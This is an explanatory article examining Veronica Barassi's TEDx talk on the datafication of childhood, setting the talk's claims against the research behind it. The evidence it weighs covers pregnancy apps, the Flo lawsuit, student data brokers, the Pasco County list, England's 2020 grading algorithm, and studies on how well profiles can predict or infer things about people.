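# Veronica Barassi's TED talk "What tech companies know about your kids"

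## The talk, the research behind it and how it reached the public

*What tech companies know about your kids* is an eleven-minute talk by Veronica Barassi, an anthropologist from Milan who studies how people live with digital technology. She gave it in Denver in November 2019 at TEDxMileHigh, a local organisation that holds events independently of the TED conferences. TED brought it to a much larger audience in 2020. Barassi was then an associate professor at Goldsmiths, University of London, and has since become a full professor at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland.

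Her subject is the *datafication* of childhood. Datafication means turning parts of everyday life into data that somebody can store, analyse and sell, as when a parent logs a baby's feeds in an app instead of a notebook. Her argument, in the transcript on the subtitling platform Amara, *What tech companies know about your kids*, runs in five steps:

1. Companies collect data about children from before birth. Parents search the web for ways to conceive, download pregnancy apps and log a newborn's naps. Later the child's school, doctor, toys and games add more. Each of these leaves a *data trace*, a record of something a person does, or that others do about them, with a digital service.
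2. Companies combine the traces into profiles. A *profile* is a set of facts and guesses about one person, assembled from data traces, that somebody uses to sort or judge them. Data brokers, companies that gather personal data from many sources and sell it, trade in profiles of children.
3. The profiles inform decisions. Banks use them for loans, insurers for premiums and employers for hiring, while police and courts use them to estimate who is likely to commit a crime.
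4. The technology cannot profile people accurately or fairly. People think one thing and say another, so their traces do not mirror them, and the software carries both the values of its designers and the faults of the data it learned from.
5. The remedy must therefore be political. Governments need to recognise *data rights*, the claims people have over how others collect and use data about them, as human rights.

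Loans, premiums, jobs and criminal justice mostly concern adults. Barassi connects them to children by saying that what companies collect about her daughters today "may be used to judge them in the future". She also tells the parents in the room that they are not to blame. Many of them probably expected a scolding about *sharenting*, the habit of posting about one's children on social media, but she sets that aside in the first minute as too small a part of the problem.

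### The Child Data Citizen project

The research began during Barassi's first maternity leave. On the project's website, Child | Data | Citizen, she recalls having a daughter in 2014 while finishing a book about activists, online privacy and surveillance. She and the other new parents she met were entering medical details into apps and posting photographs of their babies. She was struck by how little researchers knew about what happened to data inside families.

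Barassi started with pregnancy apps, in a study she named BabyVeillance. Child | Data | Citizen's *Research Findings* presents that larger project as the study's successor. Some of the early work appears in her article *Tech Companies Are Profiling Us From Before Birth*, adapted from her later book. In 2016 she analysed 3,570 user reviews of ten of the most downloaded pregnancy apps in Britain and the United States. In March of that year an update to one app wiped many users' records, and one furious woman wrote that she had lost her "kick count data". Barassi took the reaction seriously. She argues that parents get attached to such data because it reminds them of the people it is about.

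Barassi launched the main project in September 2016, according to Child | Data | Citizen's *Datafied Children*. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, later funded it with a Mid-Career Fellowship of £90,978.40 for January 2018 to June 2019, according to the academy's case study of the project, *Critical questions about "dystopian futures" being built into data protection laws*. When the fellowship began, she had already been interviewing parents for well over a year.

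The project had four parts. Barassi held 50 long interviews with parents in London and Los Angeles whose children were 13 or younger. For eight months, she followed what eight families posted about their children on social media. She examined the privacy policies, business models and patent applications of four social media platforms, ten baby and pregnancy apps, four home hubs (smart speakers and similar devices) and four education platforms. According to Child | Data | Citizen, she also studied her own family for two years, keeping notes on what it felt like to live with constant tracking.

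Her earlier accounts of the research differ a little. *The Child as Datafied Citizen* (Barassi, 2018) gives nine months of social media observation instead of eight, adds two focus groups and a year of participant observation, and lists internet-connected toys instead of education platforms. She submitted that chapter in October 2017, before the grant began, so some of the research it describes was probably still only planned. Every account gives the same number of interviews, 50.

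This kind of study is useful for showing how people live with tracking and why they put up with it. Two of the fathers Barassi interviewed, Mike in Los Angeles and Dan in London (all the names are fictional), were well-off and highly educated, and both said they had adapted to a gradual change over about ten years. Alexandra, a low-income Hungarian immigrant in London, described a shock. Her bank was closing branches, her children's school wanted online payments, and she had to wait four or five weeks for a doctor's appointment unless she booked it on a website she barely knew how to use. Mariana, a widow who worked as a cleaner in Los Angeles, had managed without email or a smartphone until 2017, when her children's school moved homework and messages to an online platform.

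Barassi developed the idea of coerced digital participation from cases like these. Other scholars had written about "digital resignation", in which people give up their data because they want a service and see no way to bargain. In Child | Data | Citizen's *Coerced Digital Participation*, Barassi goes further, arguing that when the school, the surgery and the bank all run on data, people comply because refusing would shut them out of ordinary life. She uses "coercion" in a technical sense, to mean forced compliance with rules and structures, not violence. Children are her clearest case, since other people agree to the terms for them. She calls the result a *datafied citizen*, a person whose public standing depends on what others infer from their data. *Datafied Citizens in the Age of Coerced Digital Participation* (Barassi, 2019) set out the theory in a sociology journal a few months before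 she went to Denver.

The project cannot show how common any harm is. Nobody could estimate a rate from interviews with fifty parents in two cities, and Barassi does not claim to. To learn about profiling, she asked parents to imagine what stories other people might construct from their family's data and to predict how those stories could affect their children later. Their answers are evidence of what parents fear and understand, not of what is in real profiles, which are stored on company servers where an interviewer cannot see them. Privacy policies and patents help a little, but they describe what a company allows itself to do or might like to do, rather than what it does.

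In the article from her book, Barassi writes that companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon "have the potential" to store many traces of a child under a single ID. In the British Academy case study, she presents this as something they already do. The case study also lists among its main findings that children become citizen subjects through predictions that are often biased and inaccurate. Her fieldwork supports part of that finding. Pia, a mother in Los Angeles, told her that she and her partner had tired of their baby apps and that what they had entered was messy and wrong, and Barassi found that most parents did not use such apps as the makers intended. So the data entered was often poor, but the interviews could not establish whether a company then drew a false conclusion from it and acted on it.

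This helps to explain why every statistic in the talk comes from someone else's work. The figures on health apps come from a study in the *British Medical Journal*, the news about college-planning services from the *New York Times*, the material on data brokers from researchers at Fordham University, and the policing example from the AI Now Institute in New York. TED advertises the talk as Barassi sharing her research, and a viewer could easily take the numbers for hers. Her own project appears mainly in one exchange, in which parents answer her questions with "So what?" and tell her they have nothing to hide. The talk also draws on her study of her own family, though she does not label it as such. She herself made the anxious searches she lists, about miscarriage and flying or cramps in early pregnancy.

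The talk presents the parents as a single group who all give the "nothing to hide" reply. In the book article, Barassi attributes that reply to Mike and many other parents like him, and contrasts him with Mariana, who found the data "scary" and could see how it might hurt her family. The contrast is part of an argument about class, since the parents with the least money and education had the hardest time with the change.

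### From the lecture to the stage

In 2018 Barassi gave a keynote at a conference at the University of California, Los Angeles. Its script, *Child Data Citizen*, covers much of the same material as the TED talk, but for researchers and information professionals. Comparing the two shows what she changed for the general public.

She began the lecture with three stories from her fieldwork that do not appear in the talk. Ana, a mother in Los Angeles, proudly showed her the app she used to follow her son's attendance and performance at school. When asked whether she had read the terms, Ana laughed, said of course not, and asked what choice she would have. Jay, a grandfather on a school's board of trustees, worried about pupils' data but explained that the budget forced the school to choose software on price and quality, whatever the data policy. Liz, in south London, was one of a handful of parents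 who refused to let the audience photograph the school play, because the pictures would end up on social media. The talk also omits the long passage of theory that follows these stories, in which Barassi asks what becomes of citizenship when data traces represent people, and objects that US regulators call the people in data brokers' files "consumers" even though the files include voter registration. It drops the term "datafied citizen" as well and uses "human rights" instead.

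Some lines survived almost intact. In both versions the parents shrug, and in both she replies that it matters, and then says why.

The larger change was that she became more certain. In Los Angeles she asked what kind of knowledge anyone could get from such inaccurate traces, and replied, "The truth is that so far we don't know the answer." In Denver she asked whether we can trust these technologies to profile our children, and answered no. She said they "can't profile humans", are always biased, and will never really be accurate. She had already told the researchers that algorithms have biases and can do real harm. Her claim that accurate profiling is impossible was new, and in the talk she cites no finding about the accuracy of children's profiles that would account for it.

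Her reasons for expecting inaccuracy also changed. In the lecture, she drew on fieldwork showing that parents use apps carelessly or enter misleading details on purpose to protect their privacy. Another researcher could check this by comparing an app's data with what happened in the home. In the talk, her reason was that human beings in general are unpredictable, which is easier to grasp in a few seconds but much harder to test. Barassi ended the lecture by asking the researchers for more knowledge and wider circulation of it, so that institutions would start asking questions. She ended the talk by asking the public to demand action from governments.

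In a post on Child | Data | Citizen a year after the event, Barassi credits a coach, Helena Bowen, who worked with her on the rewriting for three months. Barassi describes their work with the word "translate" and admits that she was terrified.

TED's version of the talk may be missing the original opening. *Data Rights are Human Rights*, a write-up by the organisers, TEDxMileHigh, starts with a story that is not in TED's transcript. Shortly before giving birth, Barassi received a hospital form with a clause that allowed the use of her daughter's umbilical cells in any future research. She hesitated, and a nurse told her that it was "just a form". The write-up then quotes her reflecting on that day and going straight on to "Every day, every week, we agree to terms and conditions", the first words of TED's version. Most likely she told the story on stage and an editor cut it, although the organisers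 could have been quoting from a draft. Either way, the omission matters a little, because TED's version opens with the claim that by accepting terms and conditions we give companies the lawful right to do "whatever they want" with our data. That claim follows naturally from the story of a form that asked for unlimited permission, but on its own it is a sweeping statement about the law.

### The audience

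Barassi gave the talk to about 5,000 people at the Bellco Theatre in Denver, in November 2019 according to her anniversary post. The British Academy case study gives the year as 2020, but TEDxMileHigh's interview introducing her to the audience, *Veronica Barassi on Data Rights as Human Rights*, appeared in October 2019. She announced on 30 January 2020 that the video was online. TED's daily podcast carried the audio on 11 June 2020, and another podcast, TEDx Shorts, released the talk again on 11 March 2022. Translators have worked on subtitles in languages including Italian, Ukrainian, German, Japanese, Dutch and Catalan.

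One Italian translation changed the talk's argument. The blog of Beppe Grillo, the comedian who co-founded Italy's Five Star Movement, presented the text as a transcript, but it omits the whole passage on biased algorithms and predictive policing, as well as Barassi's statement that the solution has to be political. It also contains things she did not say in TED's version, including a remark by the advertising man David Ogilvy about people not knowing their own feelings. It says that a data broker delivered a list of teenage girls within days, where Barassi said only that the broker agreed to provide one. Alongside her appeal to governments, it calls for an age limit, as with alcohol, because teenagers may come to regret what they are exposed to. An age limit would restrict children, whereas Barassi had asked for rights that would restrict companies.

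The talk had 1.5 million views by 17 November 2020, according to Barassi. An undated page from the podcast Response-ability.tech later put the figure at over 2 million. That is a large audience for the subject. Hill and Mattu's *What your smart devices know (and share) about you* (2018), a talk about the gadgets in Hill's apartment from one of TED's own conferences, has had about 2.2 million views. Martin's *It's Not Their Story to Tell* (2017), a talk on online privacy from another local TEDx event, has had about 34,000. TED promotes only a few talks from local events, and that promotion probably explains much of the gap.

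These view counts don't measure whether anyone was persuaded, read a privacy policy or wrote to a politician afterwards. Most of those viewers also had no way to check the talk against the research. MIT Press published Barassi's book *Child Data Citizen*, which describes the project at length, in December 2020, more than a year after she spoke in Denver and after the talk's first million and a half views. In the 2019 interview she had said that the manuscript was still under review.

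Barassi's influence among scholars comes from her book and articles, not the talk. In *Children as Data Subjects*, Smith, Shade and colleagues quote a complaint from 2017 that little research had looked at children as objects of digital surveillance, and name Barassi's book among the works that have since responded to it. Giovanna Mascheroni and Andra Siibak cite her regularly in their study of the subject, according to *Datafied Childhoods* (2024), a review of that study by the Bassetti Foundation. Barassi presented a later book, *I figli dell'algoritmo* ("The children of the algorithm"), at the Italian foundation in 2022. These citations show that other researchers find her work useful, but they do not test her method, and researchers could cite her without having seen the talk.

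## How children's data is collected and combined into profiles

Barassi says in her talk that data about a child starts to build up before the child is born, when a parent types a question into a search engine. In the article from her book, she recalls asking Google whether she could use a hot tub while on holiday, three weeks into her second pregnancy. She found most of her answers on BabyCenter, a parenting website. This left Google with a record of her question and BabyCenter with a record of her visit. BabyCenter's privacy policy listed 16 advertising technology partners, including Google and Amazon, that might have information about a visitor and use it to choose which advertisements to show her.

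Websites usually share information about visits by including advertising companies' code in their pages. The code runs in the visitor's browser and can leave a small file there, called a cookie, to recognise the browser later. BabyCenter arranges its pages by stage, from getting pregnant to "big kid", so a company that knows which page a parent opened can guess the child's age. Barassi describes an experiment by Janet Vertesi, a Princeton sociologist who tried in 2014 to hide her pregnancy from online trackers. According to this account, data companies value knowing that one person is pregnant as highly as basic details about as many as 200 other people.

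Apps share data in much the same way. Many developers build in a software development kit (SDK), which is another company's ready-made code for counting users, reporting crashes or placing advertisements. The company that supplies the kit can then receive data straight from the phone. Privacy researchers call this company a *third party*, since the developer is the first party and the user the second. A *fourth party* can receive the data from the third party. A parent who posts a scan on social media gives it directly to the platform, signed in under her own name.

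### A period app in court

The best evidence of what an SDK can pass on comes from a lawsuit over Flo, a popular period and ovulation tracker. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025), new users had to say in a questionnaire how the app could help them. The options were "I want to get pregnant" and "I just want to track my cycle", and later versions added "I'm pregnant". Flo promised to keep such information confidential. The users alleged that Flo labelled what people did in the app, that some of these labels recorded menstruation and pregnancy, and that SDKs from Facebook and Google sent the labels to the two companies.

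Google and Flurry, an analytics company, settled before the trial, and Flo settled during it, leaving only Meta, Facebook's parent company. On 1 August 2025, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously found that Meta had eavesdropped on or recorded users' communications with the app without their consent, in breach of California's privacy law. A Meta spokesperson called the users' claims false and said that the company's terms forbid developers to send it health data, as reported in MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds*. Trial testimony partly supported Meta, since developers choose which events to log and the Facebook code did nothing until the app triggered it, but the jury still held Meta liable for what it received.

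Judge James Donato refused in September 2025 to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. By then Meta was preparing to appeal, according to Grande's *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions* (2025). At a hearing on 30 September, Donato favoured the users' plan for damages but did not rule on it. Their lawyer estimated that there could be 1.6 million claimants, and Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025) put the possible cost in the billions of dollars. The settlements with the other companies total $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc* by the users' law firm, Labaton Keller Sucharow. At the end of October 2026 the judge said he would give them final approval, though he cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5%, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

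The case supports Barassi's claim that tracking can start before birth. Meta, one of the world's largest advertising companies, received information about pregnancies and wishes to become pregnant from Flo, an app that had promised to keep it private. But the records concerned women who used Flo between November 2016 and February 2019, and not every pregnancy results in a birth. The jury did not consider whether Meta had a file on any baby.

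Like Flo, other women's health apps shared user data. The review *Privacy, Data Sharing, and Data Security Policies of Women's mHealth Apps* covered 23 apps, 20 of which shared user data with third parties. All 23 allowed users' behaviour to be tracked, and only one let users opt out.

After a birth, parents can use apps to track feeds, naps and nappies. Many parents told Barassi that this kind of tracking was "too much work", so many babies have incomplete records or none. In the talk, Barassi says that these technologies turn a baby's health data into profit "by sharing it with others". She illustrates this with a study of rather different apps.

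### The study of 24 health apps

In *Data sharing practices of medicines related apps and the mobile ecosystem* (2019), Grundy, Chiu and colleagues tested 24 Android apps about medicines, such as apps for prescribing drugs or tracking them. They were not looking for pregnancy or baby apps, and the researcher who screened 821 candidate apps by name rejected "Pregnancy Calendar" as irrelevant.

The researchers invented a doctor, a pharmacist and two consumers rather than following real patients, and randomly assigned one of the four to each app. They ran each app 14 times to learn what it normally sent over the internet. Then they changed one detail, such as the user's location, and ran it again. If the outgoing data changed too, the app was sending that detail to someone. They repeated this last step for 28 kinds of data.

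In these tests, 17 of the 24 apps sent user data out. The developers of two more disclosed sharing in their privacy policies after new European privacy rules took effect, bringing the total to the 19 cited in the talk. The data went to 55 organisations, including some of the apps' own developers and parent companies, a wider group than the "third parties" Barassi mentions. Eighteen provided storage and similar services, while the other 37 collected or analysed data for purposes such as advertising. The apps most often sent the phone's name, its operating system version, browsing behaviour and an email address. A few sent more sensitive details, such as the user's list of drugs.

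Grundy and colleagues identified the 216 fourth parties by reading the third parties' websites and privacy policies and listing the companies with which the third parties said they could share data. They did not observe any of this sharing, but Barassi told her audience that the third parties "shared information with 216 other organizations", and she makes the same claim in her book. The researchers then calculated how far the data might spread if one person used every app in the sample, and they described the result as hypothetical. The credit reporting agency in the talk is one of these possible recipients. Barassi's claim about Google has stronger support, because the researchers found data going directly to its parent company, Alphabet, which tied with Amazon for the largest amount.

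Barassi concludes from this study that advertising companies and credit agencies "may already have data points on little babies". This was a reasonable guess about advertising companies in 2019, and the Flo trial has since made it more plausible. The evidence about credit agencies is very thin, consisting of one agency that could have received data about invented users of medicines apps.

### At home, at school and at the doctor's

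Barassi calls apps, searches and social media the tip of the iceberg. She also lists home assistants, school platforms, doctors' portals, connected toys and online games, without citing sources. To use a smart speaker or connected toy, a parent usually has to open an account with the manufacturer. The manufacturer then gets the data directly, whether or not the device also contains another company's code.

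School platforms can make money from what they know about students without selling the data. The Markup reported on a 2015 contract under which the University of Kansas paid for a year of advertising on Naviance, a college-planning platform for high schools, aimed only at White students in three states. Naviance's owner, PowerSchool, says that it has since stopped colleges from excluding under-represented groups, and that it "does not sell student or school data". The claim about not selling data may well be true, since the university would not have needed students' names if Naviance could select the students and show them the advertisement.

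In November 2026, a federal judge in California allowed four classes of Facebook users to sue Meta as groups, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*. The users allege that Meta collected their health information through tracking tools on healthcare providers' websites. The judge has not decided whether the allegations are true.

### Student surveys and data brokers

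Some of the data on sale comes from forms that students fill in. Barassi cites a 2018 *New York Times* report that data from online college-planning services used by millions of American high school students had ended up with educational data brokers. In a Fordham University study, *Transparency and the Marketplace for Student Data* (2018), Russell, Reidenberg and colleagues independently documented the same trade. Following the US Federal Trade Commission, they counted a company as a data broker only if its main business was collecting and sharing personal information.

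The trade was already old by then. In 2002 the commission brought a case against an organisation that had surveyed millions of students through their teachers and guidance counsellors. It alleged that the organisation had promised only colleges and universities would use the answers, but that a broker that helped pay for the survey sold them to marketers. The organisation and the broker both settled, as did two other companies in a similar case in 2003.

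To see the scholarships listed on Scholarships.com, students had to register through a form that asked about their race, religion and health, including depression and HIV. A sister company had the exclusive right to market the data. The Fordham researchers registered a student called "Its Private", a name they used nowhere else. Letters to that name came from colleges, the US Navy, a student lender and a firm that recruits students to sell kitchen knives, which wrote twice.

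The researchers could seldom trace data so clearly. They sent records requests to six large school districts, and none of the replies suggested that schools were supplying brokers with student data. Ten students gave them 232 letters and emails, all but 20 of which concerned colleges, education funding or the military. When they asked the senders of those 20 where they had found the student's details, only the American Red Cross answered, explaining that the student had given blood.

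After several years, Russell and colleagues could name 14 brokers that sold or advertised student data, or had done so previously. In the talk, Barassi says that these companies profiled "kids as young as two" by ethnicity, religion, affluence and social awkwardness. Russell and colleagues found evidence of the age and of the categories, but not for the same children. The age comes from LakeB2B, a broker that advertised an email database of students between 2 and 13. The addresses for two-year-olds were presumably their parents'. LakeB2B also recommended its student addresses for selling construction equipment, so the advertisement is hard to take literally.

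The categories come from other brokers, whose lists were mostly of older students. Exact Data offered a list of Jewish students in New York, one called "Rich Kids of America" and one of high school students called "The Awkward Years". That last list could simply be of teenagers, and the researchers had no evidence that anyone had rated individual students as awkward. Several brokers recommended their lists for credit card offers, as Barassi says, but the researchers could not see who bought them.

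In November 2014, a sales representative from Exact Data left the researchers a voicemail about a list they had requested. She understood their target audience to be "fourteen and fifteen year old girls for family planning services" and said she could "definitely" do it. Barassi describes these as girls "who were interested in family planning services", but the representative was talking about girls to whom somebody wanted to advertise such services. Exact Data might have met the request using only age and sex.

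The researchers did not want the list and broke off contact, according to The Hechinger Report's *Why your student's personal data could be freely bought and sold*. The university's Fordham Law News went too far in reporting that they could "easily purchase" the information. Eighteen months later, an Exact Data representative told the researchers that the email addresses and other data belonged to parents, not students. Russell and colleagues point out that this contradicts the company's advertising, and that nobody could settle whose data it was without buying a list or issuing a subpoena. Barassi is right that the broker agreed to provide the list, which is troubling in itself, but the agreement does not prove that Exact Data had one.

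### How companies match records

To build a profile, a company has to decide which records concern the same person. The easiest way is to look for a shared identifier. For example, a pregnancy app and a shopping app on one phone may both contain code from the same analytics company. If both apps send that company the phone's identifier, it can link the due date to the purchases without knowing the user's name.

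Phones provide an advertising identifier for such purposes, a code that the owner can reset. Grundy and colleagues also found apps sending the Android ID, which lasts longer. One recipient was Flurry, the analytics company that later settled in the Flo case. In its privacy policy, Flurry reserved the right to add data from its parent company, advertisers and public sources, and to connect a person's activity across devices.

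Accounts can also connect devices. When a parent signs in on a phone, a laptop and a speaker, the company can tell that all three are hers. Separate companies can compare email addresses or phone numbers to find customers they share. Brokers that sell mailing lists also rely on names and postal addresses. Many of the filters they offer, such as household income, parents' education and length of residence, describe the child's home rather than the child.

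All of these methods work badly for young children. A baby has no phone or email address, so the identifier in a feeding app is the parent's, and a company that uses it builds a file on an adult who has a baby. If two children share a tablet, the company may not know which one is playing. A new phone can break the connection with older records. When a child gets her own device, a company has to link its new identifiers to the old ones through something like a family account.

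At an indoor play area in Los Angeles in 2017, an employee asked Barassi for her daughters' names and dates of birth, along with her address, phone number and email. She could not buy tickets without giving this information. Anyone who holds that record can easily link the two children, by name, to their mother's phone number and email address.

Companies can also be confident in a match that is wrong. The Fordham legal researchers set up an email account for their study, and one student forwarded 72 messages to it. The account soon began receiving invitations to student trips, the first for a weekend at Niagara Falls. Somebody had apparently added the researchers' address to a list of students. Companies may also infer that a person is a student from as little as shopping for new electronics, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study on "the Marketplace for Student Data"*.

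### Collection, trade and the lifelong profile

Barassi makes three claims, and some are better supported than others. The first is that companies collect data about children, sometimes from before birth. There is good evidence for this, especially from the Flo trial, although much of the earliest data is, strictly speaking, about the mother.

Barassi's claim that companies trade the data is best supported for American teenagers. Brokers openly advertised lists of them, and the letters to "Its Private" show that details from a scholarship form reached other organisations. For children under 13, the Fordham evidence is mainly one broker's unreliable advertisement. App developers often provide data in exchange for a free service, such as Flurry's analytics, rather than selling it, and the supplier may then use the data for its own purposes.

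The idea of one profile that lasts from birth to adulthood has the least support. The nearest example in the Fordham study is ASL Marketing, a broker that specialises in people aged 13 to 34 and claims a database of 175 million students, young adults and parents. A girl who fills in a school survey at 14 could still be in its files at 30. But neither the Fordham researchers nor Grundy and colleagues traced any child's records from infancy into such a database. In the book article, Barassi leaves open whether data companies have the technology to follow children as they grow up.

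## How a profile could affect a child's future, and how accurate it is

Barassi fears that somebody will one day use a profile to turn her daughters down. The kinds of organisation she lists, from banks to courts, already judge adults with *predictive analytics*, statistical or machine-learning methods that estimate what a person is like or will do. The risk to her daughters depends on whether these methods use anything recorded in their childhood.

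None of the studies Barassi cites traces a child's data to a later decision about a loan, an insurance premium or a job. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act makes such use harder by regulating the reports that companies compile for decisions about credit, insurance and employment. A lender or employer who rejects someone because of such a report must tell them, and the person can dispute mistakes in it. Most unfavourable information must come off the report after seven years, though criminal convictions can stay. A lender would in any case learn far more from an applicant's repayment history than from records of how they slept as a baby.

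Advertising is a more likely route. Brokers that sell marketing lists generally say that the act does not apply to them, and a company can use a list to choose who hears about an offer. The University of Kansas's Naviance advertisements aimed at White students worked in a similar way. A teenager outside the target group would not have known they had missed an advertisement. This is close to what Barassi describes, although the students missed an advertisement rather than a place at the university.

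Some of the risk scores that courts use can count a juvenile arrest, but police and courts create that record themselves. A sheriff's office in Florida and the exam regulator in England have gone further by using school records to judge large numbers of children.

### The sheriff's list in Pasco County

In November 2020 the Tampa Bay Times revealed that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a secret list of 420 schoolchildren it thought could become criminals. The office took grades, attendance and discipline records from the school district, and histories of abuse and violence at home from the state's child welfare department. It added its own records of runaways, curfew violations, custody disputes and friendships. It then rated each pupil from "on track" to "critical" in 16 categories.

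According to the office's manual, a child qualified as "at risk" by getting one D on a report card, missing school three times in a quarter, or seeing violence at home. The schools had more than 30,000 pupils, and far more than 420 of them must have had a D, so the list cannot have included every child who qualified.

The office told neither the children nor their parents. It said the list helped deputies offer mentoring and also identified pupils at risk of self-harm or of becoming victims. The manual did not mention those risks. It encouraged deputies to look for "the seeds of criminal activity". Lieberman (2020) reported in *Education Week* that it described some of these young people as "destined to a life of crime".

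The office defended the method by citing a study that linked repeated childhood trauma to serious violent crime. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the manual cites, called such links "extremely weak". He expected the method to flag many children, most of whom would never get into serious trouble. The office refused to release the list, so outsiders could not check it.

The same office used criminal histories and social connections to compile another list, of "prolific offenders". About one in ten of the people it targeted were teenagers. Deputies repeatedly visited their homes and looked for reasons to fine the family, such as long grass or a missing house number. Four people sued, represented by lawyers from the Institute for Justice. In December 2024 the sheriff admitted that these visits had violated the plaintiffs' constitutional rights and promised never to revive the programme,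 according to the institute's announcement, *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024).

That admission does not settle whether the school list was lawful. According to the Institute for Justice's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), the court had found that the written policies were not unconstitutional in themselves, but it had left the question of how the office applied them to the four plaintiffs for trial.

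Pasco fits much of the talk's argument. Officials combined records that others had made to teach or protect children, and secretly used them to judge those children. But no app maker or data broker supplied the data, so rules for technology companies would not have stopped the sheriff.

### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the British government cancelled exams in England. Teachers submitted the grade they expected for each pupil in each subject and ranked the pupils within each grade. According to *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, a report by the exam regulator Ofqual, exam boards then calculated new grades from the ranking, the school's past results and its current pupils' earlier attainment. In effect, a school's record largely determined how many high grades it would get, and the ranking determined which pupils got them. An outstanding pupil at a school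 with poor past results could get a lower grade than her teacher had submitted.

On 13 August, A-level pupils learned that the calculation had lowered 39.1% of the grades their teachers had given, nearly all by one grade, and raised just over 2%, according to Research Professional News. After an outcry, the government reversed its decision within days and let pupils keep the higher of the two grades. In 2021 Ofqual reported that the reversal had improved more than two-thirds of candidates' results in at least one subject, and that 10% of candidates had lost three grades or more under the calculation. Only 0.2% of individual grades had fallen that far, so the 10% presumably adds up each candidate's losses across subjects.

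It is harder to say whether the method was unfair to poorer pupils. Schools Week (2020) reported that the share of the poorest pupils with a C or above fell by 10.42 percentage points during the adjustment, compared with 8.34 points for the best-off. Ofqual said this was because teachers had overestimated poorer pupils' grades by more, and it later concluded from its own research that those pupils had not been at a disadvantage. However, Ofqual was assessing a method it had helped to design, and because nobody took the exams, there are no real results to compare with either the teachers' grades or the adjusted ones.

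The case shows how an algorithm can use other people's results to decide something important about a teenager. The inputs were official results and teachers' rankings, so it has little to do with data traces or companies. The calculation was public, which probably explains why pupils could overturn it so quickly, while families in Pasco could not protest about a list they had never heard of.

### Why Barassi says AI "can't profile humans"

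Barassi's first reason is that people are too inconsistent and complex for their data traces to mirror them. In Amara's transcript of the talk, Barassi says people "feel one way and act differently". Her second reason is *algorithmic bias*, which is systematic error in a computer system's outputs that disadvantages some groups. She traces it to designers' values and biased data.

Her example is predictive policing, software that estimates where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Richardson, Schultz and Crawford studied 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed such software while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. They compared the official findings of misconduct with public information about the software. In nine of the 13, police data from the period of misconduct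 was available to the software. Chicago fed such data directly into its system. They saw an extremely high risk of this in New Orleans, and the authorities in Maricopa County, Arizona, disclosed too little for them to assess the risk there.

Barassi says that predictive policing tools "have been trained on 'dirty' data" and that their results only amplify police bias and error. Richardson and colleagues were more careful. They showed that the systems could draw on tainted records, but they did not measure bias in the predictions. Tests for such bias were still rare two years later because the companies had not published their raw data, according to The Markup (2021). PredPol, one of the companies, defended its software by saying that it did not use data on race. This defence is weak because crime records partly reflect where the police chose to look. Leaving race out would not have solved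 the problem in Pasco either. Black pupils there were twice as likely as others to be suspended or referred to the police, so a score that counted discipline could reproduce the difference.

Bias is therefore a serious possibility, but we can't tell how large it is just from the fact that humans design algorithms. Barassi says that AI can be great for predicting the course of a disease, and people with cultural values design that software too. She also doesn't ask whether a human would judge better. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that replacing judges with a machine-learning model in bail decisions could mean 40% fewer people in jail before trial, with no more crime and smaller racial disparities. This is a projection, not an experimental result, but it shows why a biased algorithm might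 still improve on human judgment.

Her claim also covers three tasks, and the evidence differs for each. Software might infer what someone is like now or predict what will happen to them later, and an institution might use either result to justify a decision.

### Inferring what someone is like

Some traits are easier to infer than others. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored what chatbots could work out about their users from conversation. Answers about users' interests received a high score (5 or 6) about 86% of the time, compared with about 45% for answers about who was in their family.

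Personality is also difficult to infer. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three language models transcripts of interviews with American adults about recent emotional and social experiences. The same people had filled in a short personality questionnaire. The best correlation between the models' ratings and the questionnaire was 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of that size accounts for about 7% of the differences between people. Earlier studies summarised in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 using social media posts and other writing.

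Newer models may do better than the ones Zhu and colleagues tested, which included the small GPT-4.1 Mini. The tested models gave very similar ratings when asked again, and a company could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy, even if the profile is weak.

### Predicting what will happen to someone

The best-known test of whether childhood data can predict a child's future was the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest based on a study of American families with children born around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest. The organisers gave 160 teams up to 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job.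 They built their models using the outcomes for half the families, then made predictions for families whose outcomes the organisers had withheld.

The organisers scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so a more sophisticated method would probably not have helped much.

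To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. They divided the error in a prediction into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here Y is what happens to a child, X is the child's record, f(X) is the prediction, and E means an average. The first term after the equals sign measures how much outcomes vary among children with identical records. No algorithm can reduce it without different data. The last term measures the algorithm's error in estimating the average outcome for those children. Better methods or more cases can reduce this error.

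The interviews gave examples of variation that the records could not explain. A boy called Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended school online, and that term he had worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. A girl called Bella began to struggle after her father died unexpectedly. These stories support Barassi's view that lives are too complicated to predict, but the reason here is that important events happened after the researchers collected the data, not that people say one thing and do another.

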